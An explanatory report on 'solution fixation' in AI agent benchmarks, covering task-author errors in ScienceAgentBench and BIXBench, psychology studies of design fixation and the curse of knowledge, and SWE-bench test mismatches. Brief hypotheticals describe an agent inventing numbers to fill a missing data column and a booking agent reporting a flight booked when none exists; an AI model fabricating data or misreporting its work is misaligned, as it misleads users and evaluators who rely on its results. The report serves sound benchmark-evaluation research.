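# Solution fixation as an explanation of why agents fail benchmark tasks

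## What solution fixation means and how an agent benchmark task is built

Solution fixation occurs when a problem solver settles on one approach so firmly that they stop considering other valid ones. Psychologists have long described the effect in people, including designers. In 2026, a group of researchers used the idea to explain why some recorded failures of AI agents turn out to be mistakes in the tests. They applied it to the people who write the tests, but an AI agent can also fixate on one approach, in which case the agent is responsible for the failure.

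One task shows how hard it can be to tell which has happened. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 102 data-analysis tasks drawn from 44 peer-reviewed publications. Task 29 uses recordings of one participant's heart, breathing and skin. The agent is instructed to locate events in the file ecg_1000hz.csv and save a table with four columns, which are the experimental condition, the mean heart rate, the mean breathing rate and the peak of the skin's electrical response. The reference solution, which is the task author's own working program, reads a different file, bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. The file named in the instruction has only one column, the electrocardiogram. It lacks the skin signal, a direct recording of breathing and a channel that marks when the events took place, all of which are in the other file. An agent that follows the instruction therefore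 cannot produce the expected table, and it fails.

One explanation is that the author wrote down the wrong file. Another is that an agent that used it had fixed on the first file it read about and stopped looking. Both files are in the same folder, the benchmark gives agents a listing of that folder with a preview of the data, and the output filename in the instruction begins with "bio_eventrelated_100hz". An alert agent might have seen that the single-column file could not be right and switched to the other.

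*BenchGuard* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) flagged the conflict with an automated audit and put it in its most severe class, for tasks that are "impossible or fundamentally broken". The team behind the benchmark agreed that it was a defect, and the team's later paper, *D3-Gym* (2026), includes a corrected edition of ScienceAgentBench with a new instruction for task 29. "Impossible" is perhaps a little strong, since an agent could pass by disobeying its instructions. But a fair test should not require that, and the main fault lies with the task.

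### The four artifacts and how a run gets its score

In this setting, an agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as working over many turns, calling tools, changing files or databases, and adapting to the results. Each attempt produces a trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations, and an outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. The trajectory may not match the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent's final message can state that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

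An execution-based benchmark gives an agent a task to do on a computer, then runs code to check the result. Tu and colleagues divide each task into four parts, or artifacts: the instruction, the environment, the reference solution and the grader. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) also lists these four for Terminal-Bench, a standard test of agents at the command line. *SkillsBench* (2026) requires every task to have them, under slightly different names.

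The instruction describes the goal in ordinary language and usually gives the name and format of the output. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), whose tasks run to hundreds of steps, the instruction "is the only specification the agent sees". ScienceAgentBench agents also receive the folder listing and, in some runs, notes from a subject expert. Chen and colleagues kept its instructions short so that they would resemble what a working scientist would ask for and leave the choice of method to the agent.

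The environment is the machine the agent works on, including its data files, software and file paths. Benchmark builders usually package it as a Docker container, a sealed copy of a computer setup, so that every run starts from the same state. The environment also affects scoring. In ScienceAgentBench, the agent submits a Python program, and the scoring pipeline identifies the packages it uses, installs them and runs the program. Otherwise, an agent could fail only because it chose a library that the scoring machine lacked.

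The agent does not see the reference solution. *Meta-Task* (2026) generates terminal tasks in a folder layout that keeps the solution separate from the files that go into the agent's container. Before any agent attempts the task, the reference solution shows that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts a correct answer. *SkillsBench* admits a task only if the reference solution passes the grader completely. This check is sensible, but it tests the solution against the grader and leaves out the instruction. The reference program for task 29 opens the right file whatever the instruction says, so it would still pass if the instruction gave the wrong filename.

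The grader is the script, test suite or model judge that decides whether the agent passed. In *Meta-Task* it is a test script that runs after the agent has finished and writes 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. ScienceAgentBench first checks whether the program ran without errors and saved its output under the correct name. If not, the success score is 0; otherwise, a second script applies a task-specific criterion. Builders may let the agent see some of the checks. In *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a set of repair tasks on scientific software, public checks help the agent debug, while private cases determine the result.

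How far an agent's solution can depart from the author's depends on the grading criterion, which varies a lot across the ScienceAgentBench examples. One task asks for a model that predicts drug toxicity, and any model passes if it reaches 0.77 on ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, so the author's own method hardly matters. Another task asks when a sleeper fell asleep and woke up, and each number must be close to the one in the reference solution. For figures, the language model GPT-4o scores the agent's picture by comparing it with the author's, and the pipeline averages the scores from three tries. When the grader compares answers with the author's own, any decision in the author's program that changes the answer becomes part of the test, whether or not the instruction mentions it.

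An undocumented choice is a decision like this, which affects the answer but is not stated in the instruction. In an example Anthropic gives from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, while the tests check one particular location. The agent may then fail "through no fault of its own". When two artifacts conflict outright, as the two filenames in task 29 do, the defect is a cross-artifact mismatch. Each artifact can look reasonable when read alone.

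The order in which a task is written helps explain such defects. Chen and colleagues describe five steps. The annotator finds a well-documented piece of published code, collects the data, adapts the code into a reference program, writes the success criteria as a script, and finally writes the instruction. So by the time the annotator explains the problem, they have already solved it in one particular way and written the test of success.

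### Where the term comes from

Tu and colleagues applied the phrase "solution fixation" to benchmark creators in April 2026, in a paper whose subtitle begins "Who Guards the Benchmarks?". For fixation, they cite "Design fixation", a 1991 paper by David Jansson and Steven Smith on designers who stay close to an example they have seen. They also cite a 1989 paper by Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber for the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining what someone who lacks your knowledge would understand. According to Tu and colleagues, benchmark creators "anchor to their own implementations" and assume that their unstated choices are obvious. As a result, the instruction leaves out too much, and the grader may test the wrong thing or reject valid answers.

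The paper combines the two ideas, but they explain somewhat different mistakes. Fixation would explain why a task author never thinks of a second valid method, while the curse of knowledge would explain why an author doesn't write down a choice they are well aware of, because it seems too obvious. The defect in the finished task can look the same either way.

Tu and colleagues introduce fixation as a "lens" for interpreting errors but do not test it. Their experiments measure how well language models find defects in benchmarks, not what the benchmarks' creators were thinking. Later in the paper, they describe gaps in instructions as "a direct consequence of solution fixation", but they offer no support for this stronger claim between the two passages.

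Other benchmark builders have described much the same problem without using the term. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) warns against reference solutions that rely on hidden knowledge, a problem it attributes to the fact that "the author knows the ground truth". In its example, a task about cleaning up invoices, the reference solution catches misspellings by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits that separate two words. This seems fair to the task's author, who also made up the misspellings, but the same method would have missed other, equally plausible typos. The paper recommends that a reference solution investigate the system as an agent would have to, running commands that reveal the fault before applying the repair.

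LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench*, an account of checking a spatial biology benchmark, comes even closer to the idea. Some tasks accepted numerical answers within a tolerance range, and some ranges were so narrow that they excluded valid analyses "the domain expert did not consider when framing the problem". That phrase nearly defines fixation in a task author, but it describes only the result. An expert might overlook a method for more ordinary reasons, such as lack of time.

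Task 29 fits the idea only loosely. Its author wrote down the wrong filename rather than leaving a choice unstated, and since all four filenames in the folder look similar, an ordinary slip would explain the mistake. Fixation or the curse of knowledge might better explain why the error remained. Subject experts reviewed each instruction alongside the reference program, and annotators then ran programs for tasks they had not written. Someone who already knows which file the program opens may overlook a wrong name, though this is a guess.

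### Who is fixated

In Tu and colleagues' paper, the fixated party is always a human on the benchmark's side, either the task author or an expert reviewing the task, and never the agent. Readers can easily miss this because, in a discussion of why agents fail, the phrase "solution fixation" suggests that the agent got stuck. The paper's claim is close to the reverse, since the agent may have found a good approach that the task author had not thought of.

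Anthropic reports a case of roughly this kind. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem from τ2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The evaluation as written counted the run as a failure, although Anthropic judged that the model had found a better solution for the customer. Whoever wrote the success criteria, rather than the model, seems to have overlooked an alternative.

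Fixation also describes agents, though the more exact term for them is premature commitment, which means settling early on one interpretation or approach in a way that prevents useful revision. An agent might decide in its first few steps what a vague requirement means and build everything on that reading, even when later evidence contradicts it. Most benchmarks are poorly suited to showing this. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, argues that existing benchmarks cannot distinguish an agent that guesses at an unclear requirement from one that would ask about it, because their tasks give agents no opportunity to ask. The score depends on whether the guess was right and doesn't show whether the agent noticed that it was guessing.

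If the task author is fixated, a failed run may be a false failure, meaning that the agent's result satisfies the task as written but is recorded as a failure. The score then understates what the agent can do, and the task needs repair. If the agent is fixated and the task is sound, the score is right and the agent needs to improve. Developers who mistake an author's error for an agent's may end up training agents to guess the habits of benchmark authors. A benchmark team that makes the opposite mistake may loosen a good grader until wrong answers pass.

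A failed run can also have more than one cause. Suppose an agent on task 29 opens the single-column file, finds no skin signal in it, and fills the missing column with invented numbers. The instruction named the wrong file, so no result from that file could fully satisfy it, but the agent is still responsible for inventing data. LatchBio had a milder form of this problem. When a task's context was missing or ambiguous, its team found it hard to tell whether wrong answers came from "lack of capability or poor instructions".

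The rest of this report examines how fixation produces a failed run, first when the task author is fixated and then when the agent is, and how common each case is. It also considers how someone with only a failed run, its trajectory, and the four artifacts could tell which of the two was fixated, or whether fixation played a part.

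## The psychology experiments behind the idea

The phrase "solution fixation" combines two lines of psychological research. In one, engineers copied bad features from a drawing they had seen. In the other, students who knew a company's profits guessed what less informed students had predicted, and their guesses leaned towards the actual figure.

Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, trace the copying experiments to older puzzle studies by Abraham Luchins and Karl Duncker, who found that people can miss an easy solution because of something they already know.

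### Water jars and candles

In experiments published in 1942, Luchins asked people to measure out a quantity of water using three jars of known size. If jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, they can measure 100 units by filling B, then pouring off enough to fill A once and C twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). Luchins gave one group a series of problems that this method, B − A − 2C, would always solve.

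Luchins then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The recipe still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 units. Most people who had practised the recipe used it again, while those who hadn't nearly always took the short route. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the recipe fails because it leaves 42 units. The short method works (28 − 3 = 25), yet many of the practised group never found it. Luchins called this state *Einstellung*, German for a mental set. Telling some participants "Don't be blind" cut the effect by roughly half.

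Duncker's candle problem involves fixation on an object rather than a method. He asked people to attach candles to a door using materials that included tacks, matches and some small boxes. The solution is to tack a box to the door as a shelf. Some participants got empty boxes, while others got boxes full of candles, tacks and matches. Everyone with empty boxes solved the problem, but fewer than half of those with full boxes did. The groups were tiny, though other psychologists have since found similar effects. Duncker thought that people who see a box used as a container have trouble seeing it as anything else, which psychologists now call functional fixedness.

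In both experiments, the comparison group shows that the problem was within people's ability, so recent experience held the others back. The 20-unit problem is perhaps the closer parallel to writing a benchmark task. The people who used the long recipe got the right answer, and they could not tell from it that they had overlooked a shorter way. A task author whose reference solution runs correctly is in much the same position.

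### Engineers who copied a flawed drawing

In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith extended the idea from puzzles, which usually have one right answer, to design problems, which have many. They gave people a short brief and asked for as many designs as possible. Some participants also received a picture of an existing solution. Condoor and LaVoie (2007), in *Design Fixation*, report that the experimenters presented this picture as a guide to the format they wanted. The examples had deliberate flaws, some of which contradicted the brief.

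The students worked on three problems. One was a bicycle rack for a car. According to *Car-Mounted Bicycle Rack*, the brief asked for a rack that was easy to mount, easy to load a bicycle onto, harmless to both bicycle and car, and suitable for all bicycles and cars. Another was a measuring cup that blind people could use in cooking. The third was a cheap, disposable coffee cup that would not spill, with no straws or mouthpieces allowed.

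导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), a user's outline of the paper on a Chinese mind-mapping site, gives some group sizes. The outline muddles the numbering of the experiments, so its details may be unreliable. For the measuring cup, it lists 31 senior mechanical engineering students, 15 without the example and 16 with it. It also lists 13 professional engineers from the structural design department of a large company in Fort Worth, Texas.

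According to the same outline, the researchers counted each person's designs and then particular features within them. For the bicycle rack, these were top-mounted racks, suction cups and railings for the tyres. For the coffee cup, they counted designs that would leak and designs with straws or mouthpieces, which the brief had forbidden. In *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2018) report that Jansson and Smith also scored how many categories of idea people produced and how original the ideas were.

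People who had seen the picture repeated its key features more often than people who had not, and the professional engineers showed the effect too. The copying continued even when the instructions told participants to avoid particular features. Someone who puts a straw in a cup after reading that straws are forbidden is probably not doing so on purpose. Crilly (2019) explains in *Creativity and fixation in the real world* that the researchers took the copying to be inadvertent because the copied features were plainly bad. Jansson and Smith described fixation as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer comes up with.

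### Doubts about the copying

Terry Purcell and John Gero, at the University of Sydney, tried to extend the result and at first largely failed. Their participants were architecture and industrial design students early in their training. Where something like fixation appeared, it seemed to depend on how familiar the students already were with existing designs. If most bicycle racks look alike, a student who draws a typical one may be remembering racks from the street rather than copying the picture.

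To separate these possibilities, Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993), in *Fixation Effects*, reused one of the original problems, chosen to control for familiarity. They recruited designers of the same discipline and experience as Jansson and Smith's participants, along with designers from other disciplines, and added a second example picture. The original picture produced clear fixation in designers from the original discipline but had no effect on the others, and the new picture had no effect on anyone. The team suggested that designers fixate on an example when it uses principles from their own training.

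This would make fixation fairly narrow, and experts should be most prone to it. But Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, found it in people with no design training. They gave 89 Temple University undergraduates the bicycle rack and coffee cup problems, and those who saw a flawed example showed significant fixation across five measures, including copied elements and copied flaws. Expertise therefore can't be necessary for the effect, though it might still change which examples people copy.

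In the same experiment, participants who were told to avoid the example's problematic elements did not fixate, unlike the warned participants in Jansson and Smith's study. In a larger study, *Following the wrong footsteps*, Chrysikou and Weisberg concluded more cautiously that such instructions "diminished" the effect. Warnings therefore seem to help in some settings but not in others.

Another objection is that people who see examples do worse on some measures, but not because the examples have constrained their thinking. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, point out that some ideas are easier to think of than others, and most people produce these first. Examples also tend to contain common ideas. If the scoring gives no credit for ideas that were in the examples, people who saw the examples lose the points that are easiest to earn. Perttula and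 Liikkanen call this the sampling probability effect.

In one experiment, 16 mechanical engineering students had 20 minutes to devise automatic watering devices for house plants. Half saw four varied examples, including a pump on a timer and an ice cube that melts into the pot. The researchers sorted every idea by its power source and by how it stored, regulated and moved the water, then counted the categories each student covered.

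| Average per student | Saw four examples | Saw no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Categories covered | 12.9 | 13.0 |
| Categories not in the examples | 6.0 | 13.0 |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Students who saw the examples did not use the examples' categories significantly more often than students who had not seen them. Perttula and Liikkanen concluded that sampling, rather than unconscious copying, explained the gap.

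The scores support them in a rather odd way. The students without examples have the same score in the last two rows, although some of their ideas fell into the examples' categories. The researchers seem to have deducted those categories only from the students who had seen the examples. If so, the gap comes from the scoring and is little evidence of how widely either group searched. The experiment also can't rule out copying, since there were only eight students in each group. Perttula and Liikkanen note that several varied examples may fixate people less than one does, and that they had told students not to reproduce the examples. About a quarter of the new partial solutions in the group with examples came just after a student had referred to an example, so the examples sometimes helped.

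Vasconcelos and colleagues question another common measure, the number of ideas, after reanalysing three earlier experiments. In two of them, participants who saw no example recorded more ideas, and more ideas in words alone, while those who saw one elaborated their ideas more. People who have just seen a detailed, annotated sketch may draw detailed sketches themselves, which takes longer than jotting down a few words. Their lower count might therefore reflect time spent drawing rather than difficulty thinking of ideas.

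Neither objection explains Jansson and Smith's result very well. Sampling can explain why people get less credit for common ideas, and careful drawing can explain why they produce fewer ideas, but neither would lead people to add a feature that the brief had forbidden. The case for fixation is therefore stronger when people copy a flaw than when they just produce fewer ideas.

### Experts who misjudged the example's effect

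*A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design* (Linsey, Tseng and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people who study design for a living would resist a bad example. The test took place at a research workshop where most of the participants were engineering academics. They had 45 minutes to design a device for shelling peanuts quickly, without electricity, in places such as Haiti and West Africa. There was a prize for the most solutions.

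Nine people received only the problem. Another 12 also saw an example solution, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells but did not separate them from the nuts. The press was also complex, costly to make and hard to control, and an engineer should have recognised these flaws. A further 10 people saw the example along with material meant to reduce their fixation on it.

The 12 people who saw only the example produced significantly fewer ideas than the nine who saw no example. They also used a larger share of its features and proposed more machines with petrol engines. Detailed drawing might explain the lower idea count, but the petrol engines are harder to explain that way. People given the extra material produced more ideas on average than those given the example alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

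When surveyed afterwards, participants who had seen the example generally agreed that it had influenced them, but those who had seen it without the extra material tended to think the influence was good. Linsey and colleagues conclude that designers "do not know when they are being influenced or fixated" by poor information. This goes a little too far, since the participants noticed the influence but misjudged its direction. The survey differences between groups were also not statistically significant. Still, designers seem to be poor judges of their own fixation, and the same caution would apply to a benchmark author who feels sure they have considered the alternatives.

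### What later reviews conclude

Reviewers have generally accepted that examples can narrow people's designs, but have criticized how loosely researchers use the word "fixation". In *Design fixation*, Youmans and Arciszewski (2014) argue that increasingly broad definitions may be undermining the research. They propose distinguishing among unconscious adherence to earlier designs, conscious blocks to change, and deliberate resistance to new ideas. A benchmark author who knows of a second method and decides to reject it would not count as unconsciously fixated, even if the finished grader looked the same.

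Reporting on a workshop of fixation researchers, Crilly and Cardoso credit the field with many useful results but call it "uncritical" about its concepts, its methods and the use of its findings. They note that most experiments cover only the early, idea-generation stage of design and usually involve physical products. Their working definition of fixation is broader. It covers any restricted search of the possible designs that results from an unconscious bias, whether the bias comes from an example, experience or an assumption, and the result need not be bad.

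The wider definition fits a task author more easily than Jansson and Smith's experiments do, since an author's bias may come from their own finished program rather than from a picture they were given. But most of the evidence concerns pictures. Crilly looked for fixation in real projects and found few detailed accounts. One of the best concerns a train designed by Kenneth Grange. Its locomotive had buffers, which help push separate carriages around a yard, even though it would stay permanently coupled to its carriages. The chief engineer acknowledged that his team had overlooked this. Nobody seems to have decided to keep the buffers, and an unexamined choice might survive in a reference program in roughly the same way. However, the case study was not designed to examine fixation, and other explanations are possible.

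### The curse of knowledge

The other line of research concerns what people believe about each other. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested whether well-informed people can ignore what they know when they predict the judgments of people who don't know it.

Fifty-one students at the Wharton School first read a short investors' report on each of eight real companies. The reports gave earnings per share up to 1979, and the students predicted the figure for 1980. They earned a dollar for each prediction within 10 percent of the actual figure. Other students later saw the same reports with the actual 1980 figure included. They guessed the first group's average prediction, also for money, and knew that the first group had not seen the 1980 figure.

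The actual figure should have been irrelevant to this guess. In probability theory, the law of iterated expectations states that a person who knows everything another person knows, and more, should ignore the extra information when forecasting that person's forecast. Camerer and colleagues measured departures from this rule with a weight, *w*:

guess = *w* × actual earnings + (1 − *w*) × first group's average prediction

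A *w* of 0 means the guesser ignored the extra knowledge completely, and a *w* of 1 means the guesser treated everyone as if they knew the answer. Suppose the first group predicted $3.00 on average and the company really earned $4.00. An informed student who guesses that the group's average was $3.40 has a *w* of 0.4, because $3.40 is four tenths of the way from $3.00 to $4.00.

Thirty-two business students at the University of Chicago made these guesses individually. On average, their guesses leaned towards the actual earnings. Thirteen of them learned the correct answer after each company, but this feedback did not reduce the bias. Another 31 students made the same guesses without knowing the 1980 figures. Their answers scattered evenly around the first group's predictions, which shows that people could do the task well enough without the extra knowledge.

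The researchers also ran two markets, each with nine informed students, who traded an asset that paid out the first group's average prediction. Trading cut the bias to about half the individual level, although the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Less biased traders made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers, which may be why the bias fell.

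Diamond Shamrock, one of the companies, is an example of how the curse might work. Its earnings rose from $3.37 a share in 1979 to $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. A reader who knows the 1980 result can easily think that this remark made it predictable, but the remark would not stand out to someone who didn't know the result. Someone who writes a data-analysis task might likewise think that a column name or a phrase in the instruction makes the intended method obvious.

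Camerer and colleagues connect the effect to hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how much one knew before learning an outcome. A task author who has solved the problem may make both errors, misremembering how hard it was to see the right approach and then assuming that the agent will see it too.

### How the two effects differ in a benchmark task

Fixation narrows what a person produces, while the curse of knowledge distorts what a person thinks others can infer. Either can occur without the other. For example, an author might write a task about cleaning heart recordings, with a program that discards the first ten seconds of each one. A fixated author would never think of keeping those seconds, but might still clearly instruct the agent to drop them. The task would then be narrow, but a competent agent could pass it.

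An author who has thought of several ways to treat the opening seconds and chosen one isn't fixated. But if they believe that any competent analyst would make the same choice, they may leave it out of the instruction. A vague instruction therefore follows more directly from the curse of knowledge than from fixation.

Fixation could still contribute, because an author can't write down a choice they have never noticed. But its more direct result would be a grader that rejects valid answers reached by another method. A fixated author who read a rejected answer might be surprised that it was correct, while an author with the curse of knowledge would be surprised that the agent hadn't known what to do.

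None of these experiments studied people who write tests for others, which involves writing instructions and deciding which answers to accept. Luchins's participants measured water, Jansson and Smith's drew cups and racks, and Camerer and colleagues' students guessed numbers. ScienceAgentBench's annotators were in a fairly similar position to Jansson and Smith's participants, since both began with someone else's solution. But the participants' example was flawed, while the annotators had good reason to think the published code they were adapting worked. Jansson and Smith also asked for as many designs as possible. A benchmark author usually needs only one reference solution, so they may stop after the first that works simply because the job is done.

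## How an author's own solution shapes the instruction and the grader

A task author who has found one working solution usually builds the rest of the task from it. They use it to decide what the instruction has to explain, take the grader's expected answer from it, and then test the grader with it. A choice the author made in the solution can therefore end up in the grader without being stated in the instruction.

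### From a solved problem to a graded task

Suppose an author has heart recordings from 20 people and wants to write a task about their average heart rate. The author first solves it with a program that discards the first ten seconds of each recording, leaves out one person whose sensor kept slipping, and takes the median of the other 19 rates rather than the mean. The answer is 71 beats per minute.

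The author then writes the instruction "Report the average heart rate across participants," which mentions none of the three choices. They build a grader that accepts any answer from 70.5 to 71.5 and confirm that their own program passes.

An agent that keeps all 20 people and takes the mean might report 73 and fail. Each of the three choices has at least two defensible options, so there are at least eight defensible analyses, and the author has run one of them. If competent analysts picked the author's option seven times in ten for each choice, only about a third would match the author on all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). A few others might still get an answer in the accepted range. Longer analyses involve more of these choices.

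The author's last check amounts to this:

grader(output of the reference solution) = pass

As in task 29, the comparison doesn't involve the instruction. The author's three choices are in both the output and the accepted range, so comparing the two can't reveal that the instruction omits them. To find the omission, someone has to work from the instruction without having seen the solution.

In ScienceAgentBench, Chen and colleagues likewise define success as whether the agent's program "accurately reproduces the result of the annotated program", their term for the reference solution. They set the drug toxicity task's pass mark at 0.77 because the reference program reached that score in all five runs. They argue that because the programs come from peer-reviewed research, an agent that can reproduce the results could do similar work for a scientist. This gives good reason to trust a pass but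 less reason to trust a fail, because two research groups can analyse the same data differently and both publish.

The benchmark's two reviews had a similar gap, because neither, as Chen and colleagues describe them, required anyone to solve a task from its instruction alone. Subject experts were asked, among other things, whether the instruction described the reference program accurately at a high level. A high-level description leaves things out, so an instruction could satisfy the experts and still lack a choice that changes the answer. The annotators who checked each other's tasks only repeated the author's own check on another computer. The reviews still caught a lot, and the team revised 41 instructions after the experts' comments and refined 29 tasks after the annotators' checks.

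Chen and colleagues noticed a related problem when people scored agents' programs by hand, using rubrics based on the reference programs. If a reference program trained a neural network and the agent used a random forest that worked just as well, the scorer might not recognize the two as equivalent.

LatchBio ran the missing check on its spatial biology benchmark by giving new experts only the prompt and the data in the second round of review. They solved 21 of the 65 problems that had failed the first round, and LatchBio kept 115 of the original 159 problems. It also slipped in ten problems that had already passed, and the new experts solved eight of them. So an expert's failure doesn't prove that a task is faulty. A success is better evidence that the instruction is sufficient, although an expert might succeed because they share the author's habits.

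*SWE-InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark of cloud infrastructure code, tries a version that takes less work. It rejects any test that the original code fails, then asks a reviewer whether "other reasonable implementations would pass". This is the right question, but the reviewer answers it by judgement, without running another implementation. If the reviewer can't think of one either, the problem remains.

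### Four cases from two benchmarks

Tu and colleagues illustrate their argument with defects from ScienceAgentBench and BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Besides the wrong filename in task 29, four of their cases show how an author's solution can conflict with the instruction.

#### Drug names and SMILES

In Task 12 of ScienceAgentBench, the agent must train a model to predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins, then use it to rank antiviral drugs against a COVID-19 target. The agent must save the ranking "with one SMILES per line". SMILES is a notation for writing a molecule's structure as text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. But the grader searches the lines for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction fails however good its ranking is.

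Chen and colleagues printed this instruction in their paper as an example, along with the success criterion that the agent's top five drugs match the reference solution's top five. Both look sensible, and the conflict is visible only in the grader's code.

Fixation only partly explains this case. The reference program presumably outputs drug names, since it has to pass the grader, and an author who had seen that output would naturally build a grader for names. But asking for SMILES is an outright error, more like a slip than the omission of a choice that seemed too obvious to mention.

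*D3-Gym* reports that the ScienceAgentBench team repaired the task by changing the instruction to ask for drug names. An agent can now pass by following the new instruction. But the grader still requires the reference model's top five, and another well-trained model might rank the drugs differently.

#### An expression filter

The other three cases come from BIXBench, which Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues released in 2025. It has 205 tasks in which an agent analyses real biological data and gives a short answer. Depending on the task, the grader is an exact text match, a check that a number falls within a range, or a language model.

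In *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), Phylo, a company that makes a biology agent, describes reviewing part of this benchmark with domain experts and publishing 50 checked questions. The reviewers had revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues and compared them with their automated audit's findings. Four of their paper's six authors list Phylo as an affiliation, so the review and the audit are not entirely separate.

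In one question, the agent has to compute the Pearson correlation between the length of protein-coding genes and their mean expression, a measure of how active a gene is. The reference solution first filters genes by total expression, but the question doesn't mention a filter.

An invented example shows how much filtering out inactive genes can change the result. Four genes with lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units and expression levels of 10, 8, 6 and 4 have a correlation of exactly −1 between length and expression. Adding one inactive gene with a length of 1 and an expression of 0 changes the correlation to about −0.08. An analyst who filters could report a strong negative correlation and one who doesn't could report almost none, and the phrase "protein-coding genes" allows either choice.

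#### A sex covariate

In another question, the agent must compare gene expression between a disease group, labelled ASXL1, and a control group. The question doesn't mention sex, but the reference solution uses the formula "~sex + condition", which estimates the effect of the disease after adjusting for sex. If one group contains more women, the simpler formula "~condition" would count some ordinary sex differences as effects of the disease, and the list of significant genes would change.

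Adjusting for sex is arguably the better analysis, and a careful agent might do it without being told, but it might also answer the question as written.

The instructions for Tu and colleagues' audit distinguish unstated details that an agent can discover while it works, such as filenames and column names, from those it can't discover in the same way, such as a choice of method, threshold or covariate. For example, an agent could learn from the data that each participant's sex is available, but not that the author decided to use it.

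Phylo's reviewers caught both of these omissions and several others where the missing detail is harder to guess. One reference solution kept 100 components in a principal component analysis, a method for compressing many variables into fewer. Another fitted a curve with four degrees of freedom. A question about "benign" genetic variants didn't specify whether to include those classed as "Likely Benign". The reviewers also sometimes added unnecessary detail. They told agents to report one difference as a decimal rather than a percentage, although the model grading the answers already accepted both.

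#### Two missing samples

In the most debatable case, the question asks about "all significantly differentially expressed genes", but the reference solution drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, before looking for those genes. All five language models in the audit flagged the removal as a serious problem, but the expert reviewers did not annotate it.

Tu and colleagues attribute the experts' silence to solution fixation. They suggest that whoever wrote the reference program probably knew a methodological reason for the removal. This might explain why the program's author didn't mention it, but not why the reviewers, who came to the benchmark later, didn't object.

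Phylo's account suggests other explanations. Phylo reports that some BIXBench reference analyses "removed samples based on unstated discretion", so its reviewers were aware of this kind of problem. They also deliberately left some questions unchanged where they thought a competent expert could fill in the details. A reviewer might have seen the removal and decided that any analyst would recognise the two samples as outliers, or might have missed it.

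In an appendix, Tu and colleagues more cautiously list the case among "strong possible inconsistencies, not confirmed defects". They propose either documenting the removal or keeping all the samples. That seems right, since even if removing the samples was good science, an agent would need some way to know about it.

### Which defects fixation would predict

Tu and colleagues sort benchmark defects into four categories, one for each artifact, with 14 subcategories in total. Their taxonomy records where a defect is but not its cause. The table below rearranges the subcategories by how well the task author's fixation and the curse of knowledge would together explain them.

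| Artifact | Predicted | Possible contribution | Not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Missing requirements | Contradiction with itself or another artifact | Task impossible as written |
| Grader | Rejection of equivalent answers; failure to handle all valid output formats | Check that differs from the instruction; wrong tolerance; random results treated as fixed | None |
| Reference solution | None | Wrong data handling, including dropped data | Wrong logic or method; wrong output format |
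| Environment | None | None | Missing or conflicting packages; wrong file paths; limits on time, network or other resources |

Of the predicted defects, the two in the grader follow most directly from fixation, and missing requirements from the curse of knowledge.

The middle column depends on the details. A tolerance might be too narrow because the author considered only one analysis or because they misplaced a decimal point. An author who has seen only one output might not realise that a random process will give another agent a different one, or might know this and forget to allow for it.

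Missing packages are mostly ordinary engineering mistakes. An author whose own computer already has a package may forget to install it in the task's container, which is an oversight about the machine rather than about other solutions. Time limits are similar, except that an author who bases the limit on their own program's running time could shut out a slower but valid method.

The category also depends on which artifact an auditor blames. In task 9 of ScienceAgentBench, the instruction and the reference solution differed on whether to report a correlation, *r*, or a different statistic, *R*². Tu and colleagues classified this as a fault in the reference solution, but the benchmark's team fixed it by correcting the instruction. The audit's rule for unclear cases favours the instruction category, and its prompt tells the auditing models that an underspecified or ambiguous instruction is the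 root cause of most benchmark bugs.

Missing requirements were the most common finding for all five auditing models, but the models had been told to expect them, so the totals are a little hard to interpret. The expert review is better evidence, because the experts identified its 24 issues without the prompt. Tu and colleagues still did the sorting, and they placed 21 of those issues in this subcategory.

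### Tests taken from merged code changes

A benchmark can have the same kind of mismatch even if nobody writes a solution specifically for it. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. Each task is built from an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the code change that resolved it. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the change, then writes its own patch.

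The tests come from the original change. Some failed before it and must now pass, while others already passed and must still pass. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) explains that a patch resolves the task only when all the designated tests pass.

Suppose an issue reports that an export function crashes on dates before 1900. A developer fixes it by adding a helper function called safe_date, and writes a test that calls safe_date directly. An agent might instead repair the export function itself. The export would then work, but the test would fail because safe_date doesn't exist. The issue never mentioned safe_date, so the agent could only have passed by guessing the name.

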